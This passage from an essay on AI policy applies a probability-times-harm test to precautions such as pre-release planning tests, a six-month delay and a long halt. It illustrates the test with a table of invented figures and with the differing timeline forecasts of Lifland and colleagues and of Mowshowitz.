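A probability of 0.30 doesn't support the conclusion that AI will out-plan governments, but it can be more than enough to justify preparing for it. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of the step × harm avoided if the step is true > cost of the precaution

The doctor uses the same reasoning about asbestos. If a survey costs £500 and would prevent £50,000 of harm in a building with asbestos, it is worth paying for when the chance of asbestos is above 1%. For AI, suppose three precautions have these invented costs and benefits, in the same units:

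| Precaution | Cost | Harm avoided if the step is true | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tests before each release | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| A six-month delay | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| A halt lasting many years | 480 | 800 | 60% |

At 0.30, the tests and the delay are justified but the long halt is not. At 0.15, only the tests are. Someone who assumes the step would approve all three, so the hidden assumption changes the policy as well as the tone of the argument. With different costs, a long halt could be justified at 0.30 too. For instance, if the harm avoided were 2,000, the halt would need a probability of only 0.24.

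This explains why people with different forecasts can want similar things. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz thinks this arrival date is less likely than not, but says he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it that soon, and that people need more time. Arguing over whether the chance is 45% or 55% would do little to help decide what to do.

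The formula is easy to misuse when the harm is enormous, since even a tiny probability then seems to justify any sacrifice. Two checks help. First, the precaution has to reduce the harm by a believable amount. A pause might not do that if it only let less careful developers take the lead. Second, the calculation has to include whatever people would lose by waiting, such as medical discoveries.

Which precautions can be ready in time depends on when TED-AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If TED-AI arrived at the end of 2027, a two-year security programme started in December 2026 would finish a year too late. They forecast a 35–65% chance of that arrival, so a company would also need some quicker protection in the meantime. Mowshowitz points out that a plan is also bad if it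 works only when the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback for a later date.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration that applies when the company either observes or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of progress it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones. A safety argument can likewise treat the step as a dated forecast likely enough to act on, if it gives the probability and the findings that would lower it.
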